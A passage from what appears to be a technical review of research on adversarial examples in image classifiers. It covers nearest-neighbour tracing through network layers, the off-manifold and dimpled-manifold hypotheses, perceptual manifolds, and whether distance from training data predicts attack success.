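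Dong and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's training features and used it to measure how typical each image was of its predicted class. A randomly chosen real image was more typical than a randomly chosen adversarial one 82% of the time for AlexNet and 93% for ResNet-18. Many of the adversarial images were therefore unusual for their predicted class, unlike Sabour's feature-matched images.

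The retrained networks kept adversarial images close to their original class, but the test was easier because the images came from attacks on the original networks. Top-1 accuracy on these images rose from below 1% to between 41% and 46% after retraining. When the team tested the retrained networks against the fast gradient sign method at the larger of two step sizes, accuracy was only 4% to 10%. The ratios in the table do not show where the images from that test lay.

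### The labels of 75 neighbours at each layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) turned layer-by-layer tracing into a classifier. At each layer of a trained network, the method finds the 75 training images closest to a new input, measured by the angle between feature vectors. For each class, it then counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. A low count means the training data support that class.

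Suppose a four-layer network misclassifies an altered 4 as a 9, and its neighbours are as follows.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled 4 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 175 |
| Labelled 9 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 112 |
| Other labels | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Of the 300 neighbours, 125 disagree with label 4 and 188 disagree with label 9, so the method predicts 4. It then compares 125 with the number of neighbours that disagree with the true label of each held-out real image. If only 15 of 750 such images have 125 or more disagreeing neighbours, the prediction has a credibility of 2%, a sign that the training data support it poorly.

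Papernot and McDaniel counted how many different labels appeared among each traffic-sign image's 75 nearest neighbours at every layer. The number fell towards the output for both clean and adversarial images, but in the lower layers it was higher for adversarial images. They concluded that an attack introduces ambiguity early and that later layers turn it into a wrong answer. They compared adversarial images only with clean ones, so the result doesn't rule out that random noise of the same size would also mix the neighbours' labels.

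Their accuracy figures show how much the neighbours depend on the attack. Each cell gives the percentage of adversarial images classified correctly, first by the ordinary network and then by the neighbour-based method.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 27.1 → 54.9 | 9.3 → 28.6 | 12.3 → 22.3 |
| Basic iterative (many small steps) | 0.7 → 16.8 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 6.5 → 13.6 |
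| Carlini–Wagner (smallest change) | 0.7 → 94.4 | 4.7 → 80.5 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the ordinary network almost every time, yet for most of the attack's images, the correct class still had the most combined support across all layers. The method weights all layers equally, so these figures do not show whether the support came from early or late layers.

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked their own method with Sabour's feature matching. They targeted the first layer and used the most similar image from another class as the guide. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. The successful images they show look ambiguous or resemble the wrong digit, which suggests that an image has to change visibly before its first-layer neighbours come from the wrong class. They did not try this attack on all layers at once, which would test the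 method more directly.

They argue that an adversarial image starts in the correct class, so some layer must move it to the wrong one. The image does start in the correct class if we go by the label a person would give it, but its neighbours may not belong to that class. Kotyan and colleagues found that in ResNet-50, even an unaltered image may have close neighbours from other classes at intermediate layers. There may therefore be no single layer that moves an adversarial image from the correct class to the wrong one.

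### How the attack changes the neighbours

In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) traced handwritten digits through VGG16 and classified each one by its nearest neighbour at four layers. The table shows the percentage classified correctly. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

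| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Fast gradient sign | 69 | 45 | 26 | 23 |
| Projected gradient descent | not given | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Under the single-step attack, images drifted gradually through the layers. Under projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, most images had a neighbour from the wrong class by layer 7. The layer at which an image appears to change class therefore depends partly on the strength of the attack.

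Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, compared attacks that keep different measures of change small: the number of pixels changed (L0), the total change (L1), the straight-line distance (L2) and the largest change to any pixel (L∞). They made about 12,000 adversarial images for each of three small networks, two trained on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs. At each layer, they found each adversarial image's nearest neighbours among training images from the correct class and the wrongly predicted class, and calculated what share came from the correct class.

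The table combines the average size of the changes on CIFAR-10 with the general pattern of neighbours in the late layers.

| Measure kept small | Pixels changed | Straight-line distance | Largest pixel change | Neighbours in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 | 2.19 | 0.81 | slightly more from the wrong class |
| L1 | 66 | 0.29 | 0.11 | often more from the correct class |
| L2 | 429 | 0.21 | 0.04 | often more from the correct class |
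| L∞ | 1,023 | 1.46 | 0.03 | almost all from the wrong class |

The L∞ pattern appeared after several layers in the CIFAR-10 network and in one of the two digit networks. In the other, a convolutional network, the neighbours switched only at the end.

A network's output layer classifies an image by which side of a boundary it falls on, not by a vote among its neighbours, so the network can misclassify an image whose neighbours mostly belong to the correct class. Suppose the boundary is at 2 on a single axis, with correct-class training images at 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 and wrong-class images at 2.6, 2.7 and 2.8. An adversarial image at 2.05 is on the wrong side, but its three nearest neighbours all belong to the correct class.

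This example also suggests that the attacks differ because of when they stop. The L0 attack stops as soon as the label changes, and the L1 and L2 attacks search for changes just large enough to change it. The L∞ attack looks for the most damaging image within its limit, so its images can end up well past the boundary. The total amount of change is a weaker explanation, since the L0 images moved farther from their originals in straight-line distance than the L∞ images did. To separate the effect of the distance measure from that of the stopping rule, researchers could stop all four attacks at the same level of confidence in the wrong class.

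Pócoš and colleagues checked the pattern with a method that can compare layers of different sizes. At each layer, they found the weighted blend of nearby training images that best reproduced the adversarial image's features. They then applied the same weights to the training images' pixels and measured the blended image's distance from each class in pixel space. The blends generally moved towards the predicted class in later layers, and the L∞ attack had the largest effect.

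Both methods consider only two classes, so a sample far from both can still appear to belong to one of them. The team therefore also measured how well the adversarial images mixed with test images in both digit networks. The adversarial images mixed well, though less so towards the output. Noise patterns that the networks classified with at least 95% confidence stayed almost completely separate. These patterns fit the definition of a blind spot much better than the adversarial images do.

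### Recent work on vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. A vector called the class token collects information from the patches for the final prediction. Layer-by-layer studies of these models from 2025 and 2026 tend to use measures other than the labels of neighbouring training images.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares the features of each adversarial image with those of its clean original. In layers 0 to 2, the attack's effects were confined to a small share of neurons. The comparison measures how far an image's features have moved, but not whether they have moved towards another class's training data.

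*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the model's final classifier to the class token at each intermediate layer and records where the correct class first becomes the prediction. This locates the token relative to the classifier's decision boundaries but, again, does not measure its distance from training images. The classifier is trained on last-layer features, so its predictions at early layers may mean little.

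*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports attacks on different layers of DINOv2, an image model whose features are used for many tasks. At the same level of image distortion, attacks on the last layer damaged classification and segmentation the most, and attacks on the middle layers damaged them the least. The paper does not explain why the middle layers had the least effect, and a steady build-up of damage from layer to layer would not obviously produce this pattern.

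### Finding the layer that causes the error

Tracing shows where an image's neighbours change, but the cause may lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several. Suppose an attack shifts an image's features by 0.1 at the first layer and each later layer triples the shift, to 0.3, 0.9 and 2.7. If the midpoint between two classes is 2 units away at every layer, the neighbours change at the fourth layer, even though it amplifies the shift no more than the second and third layers do.

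To test for a cause, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the result. Asadi and colleagues did this by adjusting the features at layer 7 to counteract an attack. For fast gradient sign images, the adjustment raised nearest-neighbour accuracy at that layer from 45% to 89%, but accuracy fell to 61% at layer 10 and 55% at layer 13. For projected gradient descent images, it rose from 18% to 59% at layer 7, then fell to 21% and 19% at those later layers. The later layers apparently amplified whatever error the adjustment had left.

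The adjustment used statistics from a similar training image, which would often belong to the correct class, so some of the recovery may come from that image. Replacing all the features at a layer with those of the unaltered original would avoid this problem but would not identify the cause. In a network that passes information through one layer at a time, every later layer would then compute exactly what it computes for the original, whichever layer the researcher chose. A more informative experiment would replace only some of the features and test which ones restore the correct label.

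## Experiments and theory on distance from the data manifold

Tracing an image through a network's layers can show where its neighbours change class, but not why misclassified inputs lie so close to real images. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, training constrains the classifier only near the data manifold, so a small step off the manifold can produce a wrong label.

The hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and that classifiers mislabel them for that reason. Evidence for the first claim is easy to find but provides little support for the second, because almost any change to an image moves it off the manifold. If the manifold has *k* dimensions and the image has *n* pixels, on average only *k*/*n* of the squared length of a random change lies along the manifold. When *k* is much smaller than *n*, even harmless noise therefore moves the image off the manifold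 at nearly a right angle.

Synthetic data allow better tests because the researcher knows exactly where the data manifold is. The researcher can measure how far a sample has moved from the manifold, or confine an attack to it and check that the true class has not changed.

### Errors on the surface itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used one of the simplest curved surfaces in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

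The attack takes small steps that increase the classifier's loss and rescales the point to its original length after each step, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its true class. The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but the attack still found errors on the spheres. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

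Ten thousand points form about 50 million pairs, and a new point forms about 25 million pairs with the training points the network saw on the inner sphere, so its nearest training example is probably also about 1.25 away. By that measure the whole sphere is nearly empty, yet the network labels almost all of it correctly. So a blind spot, or lack of nearby training data, can't by itself cause an error here, and distance from the training data probably wouldn't separate the errors from the correctly labeled points.

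A simpler network explains how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. Its score for a point is

Σ αᵢ*z*ᵢ² − 1,

where *z* is the point after a rotation, the αᵢ are learned weights, and a negative score means the inner sphere. The network is perfect only if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Suppose half of them are 1.1 and half are 0.45, so that every weight is wrong. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all the axes, and its score is close to the average weight minus 1, or −0.225. A random point on the outer sphere scores about 0.31. Both are correct, because the wrong weights average out. But the inner-sphere point that lies exactly along an axis with weight 1.1 scores 0.1, so the network puts it on the outer sphere. Random test points almost never come near such an axis, whereas an attacker can head straight for one.

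When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its 500 weights were out of range (325 in the text, 394 in a figure caption). When they trained it on new points throughout, every weight ended up in range and no errors remained.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these data. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

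Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve and *n* is the number of dimensions. The proof rests on an older geometric result: errors covering a fixed area are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a single round cap. In high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, and nearly all of the sphere's area is close to the equator. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Doubling the distance therefore takes a ten-thousandfold reduction in errors. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and those with measurable error rates came close to the limit.

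The limit does not apply to real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that contained 1% of the images and lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. A convolutional network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. Errors could geometrically have been much farther from the data, so something else must explain why the network's errors are so close.

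The spheres refute the strongest form of the hypothesis, that adversarial examples exist only off the manifold, but they are a poor model of images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* points out that a point on a 500-dimensional sphere doesn't look like anything, so "too small to notice" has no meaning for it. The two classes also lie on separate surfaces, which leaves no hard cases between them.

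### Leaving a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues measured how far ordinary adversarial examples move from a manifold of images. They used their FONTS dataset of synthetic letters A to J, which has 960,000 training images and 40,000 test images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stopped as soon as the predicted letter changed.

To find the nearest manifold point to an adversarial image *x*, they searched for the settings *z* that minimise

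‖dec(*z*) − *x*‖,

where dec is the program that draws a letter from its settings. The letter and font stayed fixed, and the search varied the shift, shear, size and rotation. The remaining difference is the image's distance from the manifold. For 4,377 adversarial images, the nearest manifold point was almost always the original test image, so the distance from the manifold was nearly equal to the size of the change.

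The manifold is unknown for EMNIST, a set of real handwritten characters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each test image by the flat surface through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours. They then projected the corresponding adversarial image onto that surface. The result was the same for 3,837 adversarial images, and they concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction.

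Random noise would also move an image almost perpendicular to the manifold. The FONTS search has six adjustable numbers and the images have 784 pixels, so a random change has less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. For the 50-neighbour surface, the share is about 6%, so the perpendicular part is still about 97% as long as the whole change. The measurement confirms where adversarial examples lie but cannot show that their position makes the classifier fail.

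The team then attacked the settings instead of the pixels, changing each setting by up to 0.3 to increase the classifier's loss on the resulting image. On FONTS, this produced misclassified letters that look shifted, sheared or turned. For the real datasets, they trained a separate generative model on each class and attacked its latent codes, which made changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

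Stutz and colleagues count on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors because the data source could have produced the same images. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed, except in networks that had adversarial training. The link between test error and on-manifold attack success was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the generated images were less like real ones.

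The errors on the spheres fit this argument, because they are generalisation errors by definition and the simpler network stopped making them when it had enough data. But a test set of 20 million points contained none of these errors, so a low test error is weak reassurance about on-manifold attacks when the data have many dimensions.

### Attacks confined to the latent space of drawn curves

*When adversarial examples are excusable* reports the most favourable evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis. Its classifier decides whether a single curve, shown in a 60 by 60 pixel image, crosses itself. In the main version of the task, 1,200 latent numbers determine each curve, and a program computes the true label from 100 points along it. The researchers could therefore change the latent numbers and recompute the label each time, without assuming that a small change preserves it. Some curves are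 hard to classify because a loop almost touches another part of the curve.

They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million images without repeating any.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 98.75% |
| Standard | Latent numbers, most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Standard | Pixels, total change of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With random pixel noise | Pixels, total change of 0.15 | 92.84% |

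Distances in latent space and pixel space are not comparable, so comparing one latent attack with one pixel attack would prove little. The researchers partly addressed this by trying nine sizes of latent change, from about 0.02 to 4.8, of which 0.075 was the most damaging. Larger changes altered the true label more often and could turn a difficult curve into an easy one. This kind of search can still miss errors because they may be very rare, as the spheres show.

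The team also measured how hard each image was by the smallest latent change they could find that altered its true label. Only 6% of ordinary images were within 0.01875 of such a change, compared with 53% of the images that the network got wrong without any attack. Errors from the latent attack also tended to be harder than ordinary images, though not as hard as the unattacked errors. "Excusable" in the title means that some adversarial examples are hard in this way. Errors from the pixel attack were no harder than ordinary images, and many were obvious mistakes.

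The last row of the table comes from a test of whether attacks succeed because they move images off the manifold. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel to the training images, reasoning that this would expand the manifold enough to contain the attacked images. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and they attribute 92% of the successful attacks to leaving the manifold.

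The improvement is real, but the inflated manifold is a doubtful explanation. Noise of that strength over 3,600 pixels almost always has a total length between 4.6 and 5.0. Images that differ from a clean one by only 0.15 are therefore almost as rare in the noisy training set as in the original. Training on noise may instead make the classifier's response smoother over a wide region around each image. That would still support a role for off-manifold training data, even if the data included almost no images like the attacked ones.

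### When a generative model stands in for the manifold

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* appears to contradict these results, because it reports a higher success rate for approximately on-manifold attacks. One version of the attack searches the latent codes of a generative model conditioned on the image's class. The table gives accuracy under multi-step attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The adversarially trained networks had been trained on pixel attacks.

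| Dataset | Standard network, pixel attack | Standard network, latent attack | Adversarially trained, pixel attack | Adversarially trained, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

For standard networks, the latent attack did more damage than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. The large differences for adversarially trained networks are less surprising, because those networks were trained on one attack and tested on another. A digit classifier trained on latent attacks showed the reverse pattern, with 96.78% accuracy against them but 2.11% against pixel attacks. These results are good evidence that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that one is stronger.

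The sizes of the attacks are also hard to compare, because a small change to a latent code can change an image a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the code by up to 0.1, a limit the researchers chose by looking at the quality of the generated images.

An imperfect generative model could account for part of the conflict, because the surface its images lie on may differ from that of the real data. The two surfaces may differ in topology, meaning the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as its number of separate pieces and holes. Generators are usually continuous functions on a connected latent space, so their outputs also form a connected set. If the real data form two clusters on a line, one near 0 and the other near 4, such a generator can produce both 0 and 4 only if it also produces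 every value in between. To avoid this, its latent space would need the same topology as the data, with a separate piece for each cluster.

Points in the gap may be so rare among random outputs that the generator looks excellent. An attacker who searches the latent codes can still find them, and they are attractive targets because the classifier has no training data there. The attack would then count as on-manifold under the generator, although the sample lies off the real manifold. Using a separate model for each class, or conditioning one model on the class, removes the need to bridge two classes. It does not help when one class has several separate pieces, such as handwritten 7s with and without a crossbar.

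This explanation fits the contrast between the curves, whose generator is exact, and the photographs, whose generator is learned. But the curve classifier also had far more training data. When it was trained on only about 33,000 images, its accuracy was 89.35%, and the results of Stutz and colleagues suggest that such a classifier would have more on-manifold errors. Running the latent attack on that weaker curve classifier would separate the effect of the generator from that of the training data.

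The 2022 study also includes a fairer comparison that needs no generator. The researchers found the principal directions of variation in each CIFAR-10 class and confined attacks of equal total size to either the 500 directions with the most variance or the 500 with the least. Accuracy fell from 92.14% to 12% for the high-variance directions and to 22% for the low-variance ones. However, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways. If so, most steps within the 500 high-variance directions would also leave the manifold.

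### The dimpled-manifold account

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason why the decision boundary would pass so close to real images. In a simplified picture, the images form red and blue clusters on a flat sheet halfway up a box. Shamir and colleagues argue that training first pulls the boundary towards the whole sheet ("clinging"), rather than building vertical walls between the clusters as one might expect. Training then bends the boundary slightly below the red clusters and slightly above the blue ones ("dimpling"). Every image ends up on the correct side, but a short step straight up or down crosses to the other class.

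They observed both phases in small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data. For CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. The distance was already small before training, so clinging only partly explains it. They consider their account compatible with the rival view that classifiers rely on brittle but predictive features.

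Under this account, adversarial changes should be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues tested this by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder and dividing the length of each adversarial change by the length of its component along the manifold. For a random change in *n* dimensions and a manifold of *k* dimensions, this ratio is about √(*n*/*k*). They also compared the lengths of changes made by attacks confined to the manifold with those made by unrestricted attacks.

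| Dataset | Image dimensions | Manifold dimensions | Ratio for a random change | Ratio for an adversarial change | Length of on-manifold attack relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Adversarial changes were more perpendicular to the manifold than random ones only on CIFAR-10. They were less perpendicular on the other two datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a boundary that lies parallel to the manifold. The last column doesn't clearly support such a boundary either. On-manifold attacks had to travel 3.6 to 6.2 times as far, but a classifier equally sensitive in all directions would produce factors of about 5 to 7, because an attacker has fewer directions to choose from on the manifold. This difference in the number of directions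 also helps explain why the results differ from those of the high-variance test, which gave both attacks 500 directions.

The approximated manifold is also coarse relative to the size of adversarial changes. On CIFAR-10, the average adversarial change had a length of about 0.30. Shamir and colleagues give two conflicting error figures for their autoencoder, which put the average image either about 0.55 or 7.88 from the approximated manifold. In both cases, the image is farther from the manifold than from its adversarial example. The low-dimensional experiments illustrate the account well, but there is little evidence that it describes large image classifiers.

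Salvatore and colleagues object more generally to explanations based on the data manifold. If adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, as Stutz and colleagues found, leaving it cannot fully explain them.

### How much of the input space a class occupies

Their alternative starts from the classifier instead of the data. For each class *c*, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9:

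{*x* ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9}.

Here *D* is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The set contains every image the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, including images that look like static to a person. The question is now how much of the input space the classifier assigns to each class, rather than how far a sample lies from the data.

To sample from the set, the researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels to raise the network's confidence in the chosen class, stopping once it passes 0.9. They then measure how widely the samples spread, using the participation ratio

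(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the *j*th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in *m* directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is *m*. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with variances of 5 and 1, it is 36/26, or about 1.4.

| Network | Image dimensions | Participation ratio, perceptual manifold | Participation ratio, natural images of a class |
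|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks tested, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a text, so for CLIP the researchers used a high matching score in place of confidence. A string of random letters gave about the same participation ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

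Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between 3,060 and 10 exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. However, the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which is different from dimension in the strict sense. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so any image above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even for the most robust networks. A set can also spread evenly in every direction and still have a small volume.

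The researchers use a simplified model to connect this spread to adversarial examples. Suppose the perceptual manifold is a solid ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random in the *D*-dimensional space of images. The average squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max{0, √(*d*/6) − *R*}²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The derivation compares the random image with the ellipsoid's centre. Both have coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the difference in each coordinate has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in *D* − *d* of the directions, and each of those contributes its full 1/6. Within the ellipsoid's own *d* directions, the image is about √(*d*/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts.

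With *D* = 3,072 and *d* = 10, the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii uniformly between 6 and 30 and report that the squared distance falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only about 11 for those radii because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, ignoring the short axes along which many images stick out. A calculation for the actual ellipsoid gives about 50.

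Both values are larger than a typical adversarial change. An attack that alters each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3. The model therefore explains why broader regions should be closer to everything, but with these radii it still places them too far away for such an attack to reach.

If the hypothesis is correct, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with lower participation ratios, and those manifolds should be farther from a random image. Both predictions held when the team tested them on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. The squared distance from a random image was about 600 for the narrowest perceptual manifolds and close to zero for the broadest. Distances from real photographs to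 the truck class were slightly shorter than distances from noise but followed the same pattern.

In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the deer, dog and horse classes were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,016 and none of the samples were recognisable. A network can therefore gain considerable robustness while its perceptual manifolds remain very broad.

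The two tests are not fully independent, because both depend on how far the search moves from its starting noise. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change makes any noise image a confident "cat", the finished samples are nearly the same as the starting images. Their participation ratio must then be close to 3,072 and their distance from the start close to zero, so the second result largely repeats the first. The experiment's best-supported finding is that, for almost any noise image and any class the researcher chooses, there is a very similar image that standard networks confidently assign to that class.

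The confidence threshold may also bias the results towards the hypothesis. Robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, so many real images of a class fall outside its perceptual manifold. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by the same number above 1 would raise its confidence without changing its predicted labels. This would enlarge the perceptual manifolds but leave the network exactly as easy to fool. Repeating the 18 comparisons after matching the networks' confidence on real images would show how much of the correlation depends on differences in confidence. Even if the correlation survived, it would not establish that narrowing the perceptual manifolds makes a network robust, since adversarial training could cause both.

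Studies of individual misses could add a control that tests the classifier on random inputs. In the ransomware study, Chen and colleagues explained Text-CNN's misses by the position of the generated logs. If Text-CNN also labels random sequences of file events benign, the benign class occupies most of the space of possible logs. An attacker could then evade detection by avoiding resemblance to known ransomware, without having to resemble harmless software.

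## Whether distance from the training data predicts a miss

If a sample's position explains why a classifier misses it, distance from the training data should predict misses. To test this, a researcher would measure the distances, predict which samples the classifier will miss, and only then run the classifier. This is a harder test than explaining known misses, because a researcher who knows which samples were missed can usually find some measure that makes them look unusual.

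In a fair test, researchers choose the latent space, distance measure and threshold before seeing the results. They also include altered samples that the classifier gets right, because if all altered samples lie far from the training data, distance can show which samples were altered but not which ones will evade the classifier.

Published studies only approximate this test. Some measure unaltered images and predict which of them an attacker can exploit. Others measure altered samples and try to tell them apart from unaltered ones.

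### Distance and adversarial training

*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* examines adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training uses attacks on the training images only, so the researchers expected it to protect test images less if they were far from the training images.

The researchers measured each test image's average distance to its five nearest training images in a network's feature space. They then attacked test images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's prediction without changing any pixel by more than the limit used in training, which was 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST clothing images and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

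The attack success rate tended to rise with distance on all three datasets. The trend also appeared when the researchers measured distances in the features of an ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't depend on the attacked network's own features. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five gave similar results.

This is evidence that distance predicts misses, since the researchers measured each image's distance from the training data before attacking it. However, it applies to networks that resist some attacks. Attacks on ordinary networks succeed against almost every image, near or far, so distance can't predict much about which ones will succeed.

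Distance may also be a stand-in for difficulty. An unusual image is likely to be far from the training set and close to the decision boundary, where a small change can alter its predicted label. Comparing images at equal distances from the boundary would show whether distance from the training data still helps predict misses. The measure also ignores class, so an image surrounded by training images of the wrong class counts as close to the training data.

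The study also compares whole datasets by estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions. This divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The table gives the divergence measured with features from each kind of network.

| Dataset | Divergence, adversarially trained features | Divergence, ordinary features | Normalised distance | Attack success |
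|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.423 | 6.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.119 | 0.095 | 0.399 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.672 | 37.9% |

Both divergences rank the datasets in the same order as attack success, but the normalised distance puts the digits closer to their training set than the clothing images are to theirs. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and the different attack limits make their success rates hard to compare. The divergence estimates also come from t-SNE projections, which can distort density.

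The researchers' statement that about half of CIFAR-10's test images lie in blind spots may not be based on distance. Ordinary errors and successful attacks together account for 46% of the test images, close to the stated half. If they placed images in blind spots because attacks on them succeeded, the figure cannot support the claim that distance predicts whether an attack succeeds.

### Small changes in brightness

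The same researchers then looked for valid images just outside the range of the training data. They reduced the contrast of the handwritten digits and, in some versions, lightened the whole image. The network classified the altered digits as accurately as before.

The same change is relatively larger in an image with less contrast, so the researchers also reported success under a limit reduced in proportion to the contrast. The background brightness in the table is calculated from their settings, where black is 0 and white is 1.

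| Contrast | Background brightness | Accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, reduced limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | same limit |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% (0.27) |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% (0.27) |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% (0.24) |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% (0.24) |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% (0.21) |
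| 0.7 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% (0.21) |

The researchers report very similar results for two other defences, both of which come with mathematical guarantees of robustness.

Distance did not predict this collapse. For the digits with a contrast of 0.7 and a background of 0.15, attack success rose from 9.7% to 98.6%, but the distribution of distances to the training set barely changed. The researchers concluded that they could not reliably detect the altered images by distance. They still describe the images as lying in blind spots, which they define as regions far from the training examples in some embedding space. Another latent space might show the shift more clearly, but if it were chosen after seeing the failures, it would not have predicted them.

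The sum of the background brightness and the attack limit is a simpler quantity and fits the results better. It is the lightest shade the attacker can give the background. Across the 13 success rates in the table, success never falls as this sum rises. It is 9.7% at a sum of 0.30, 52.3% at 0.34, 82.5% at 0.37 and 99.95% at 0.60. The clothing images follow the same pattern with one small exception.

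This suggests that the network became robust by ignoring anything darker than a cut-off slightly above 0.3. That would work on black backgrounds, where an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 could not reach the cut-off. A lighter background starts closer to the cut-off, so the same attacker might reach it. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits their view that the training set lacked images with lighter backgrounds. The gap in the training data would then be in background brightness, which their distance measure hardly reflects.

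### Conflicting labels in network traffic

Detection studies test a related prediction. In these studies, a detector is a second program that flags inputs an attacker may have altered. Its detection rate is the share of altered samples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered samples it flags.

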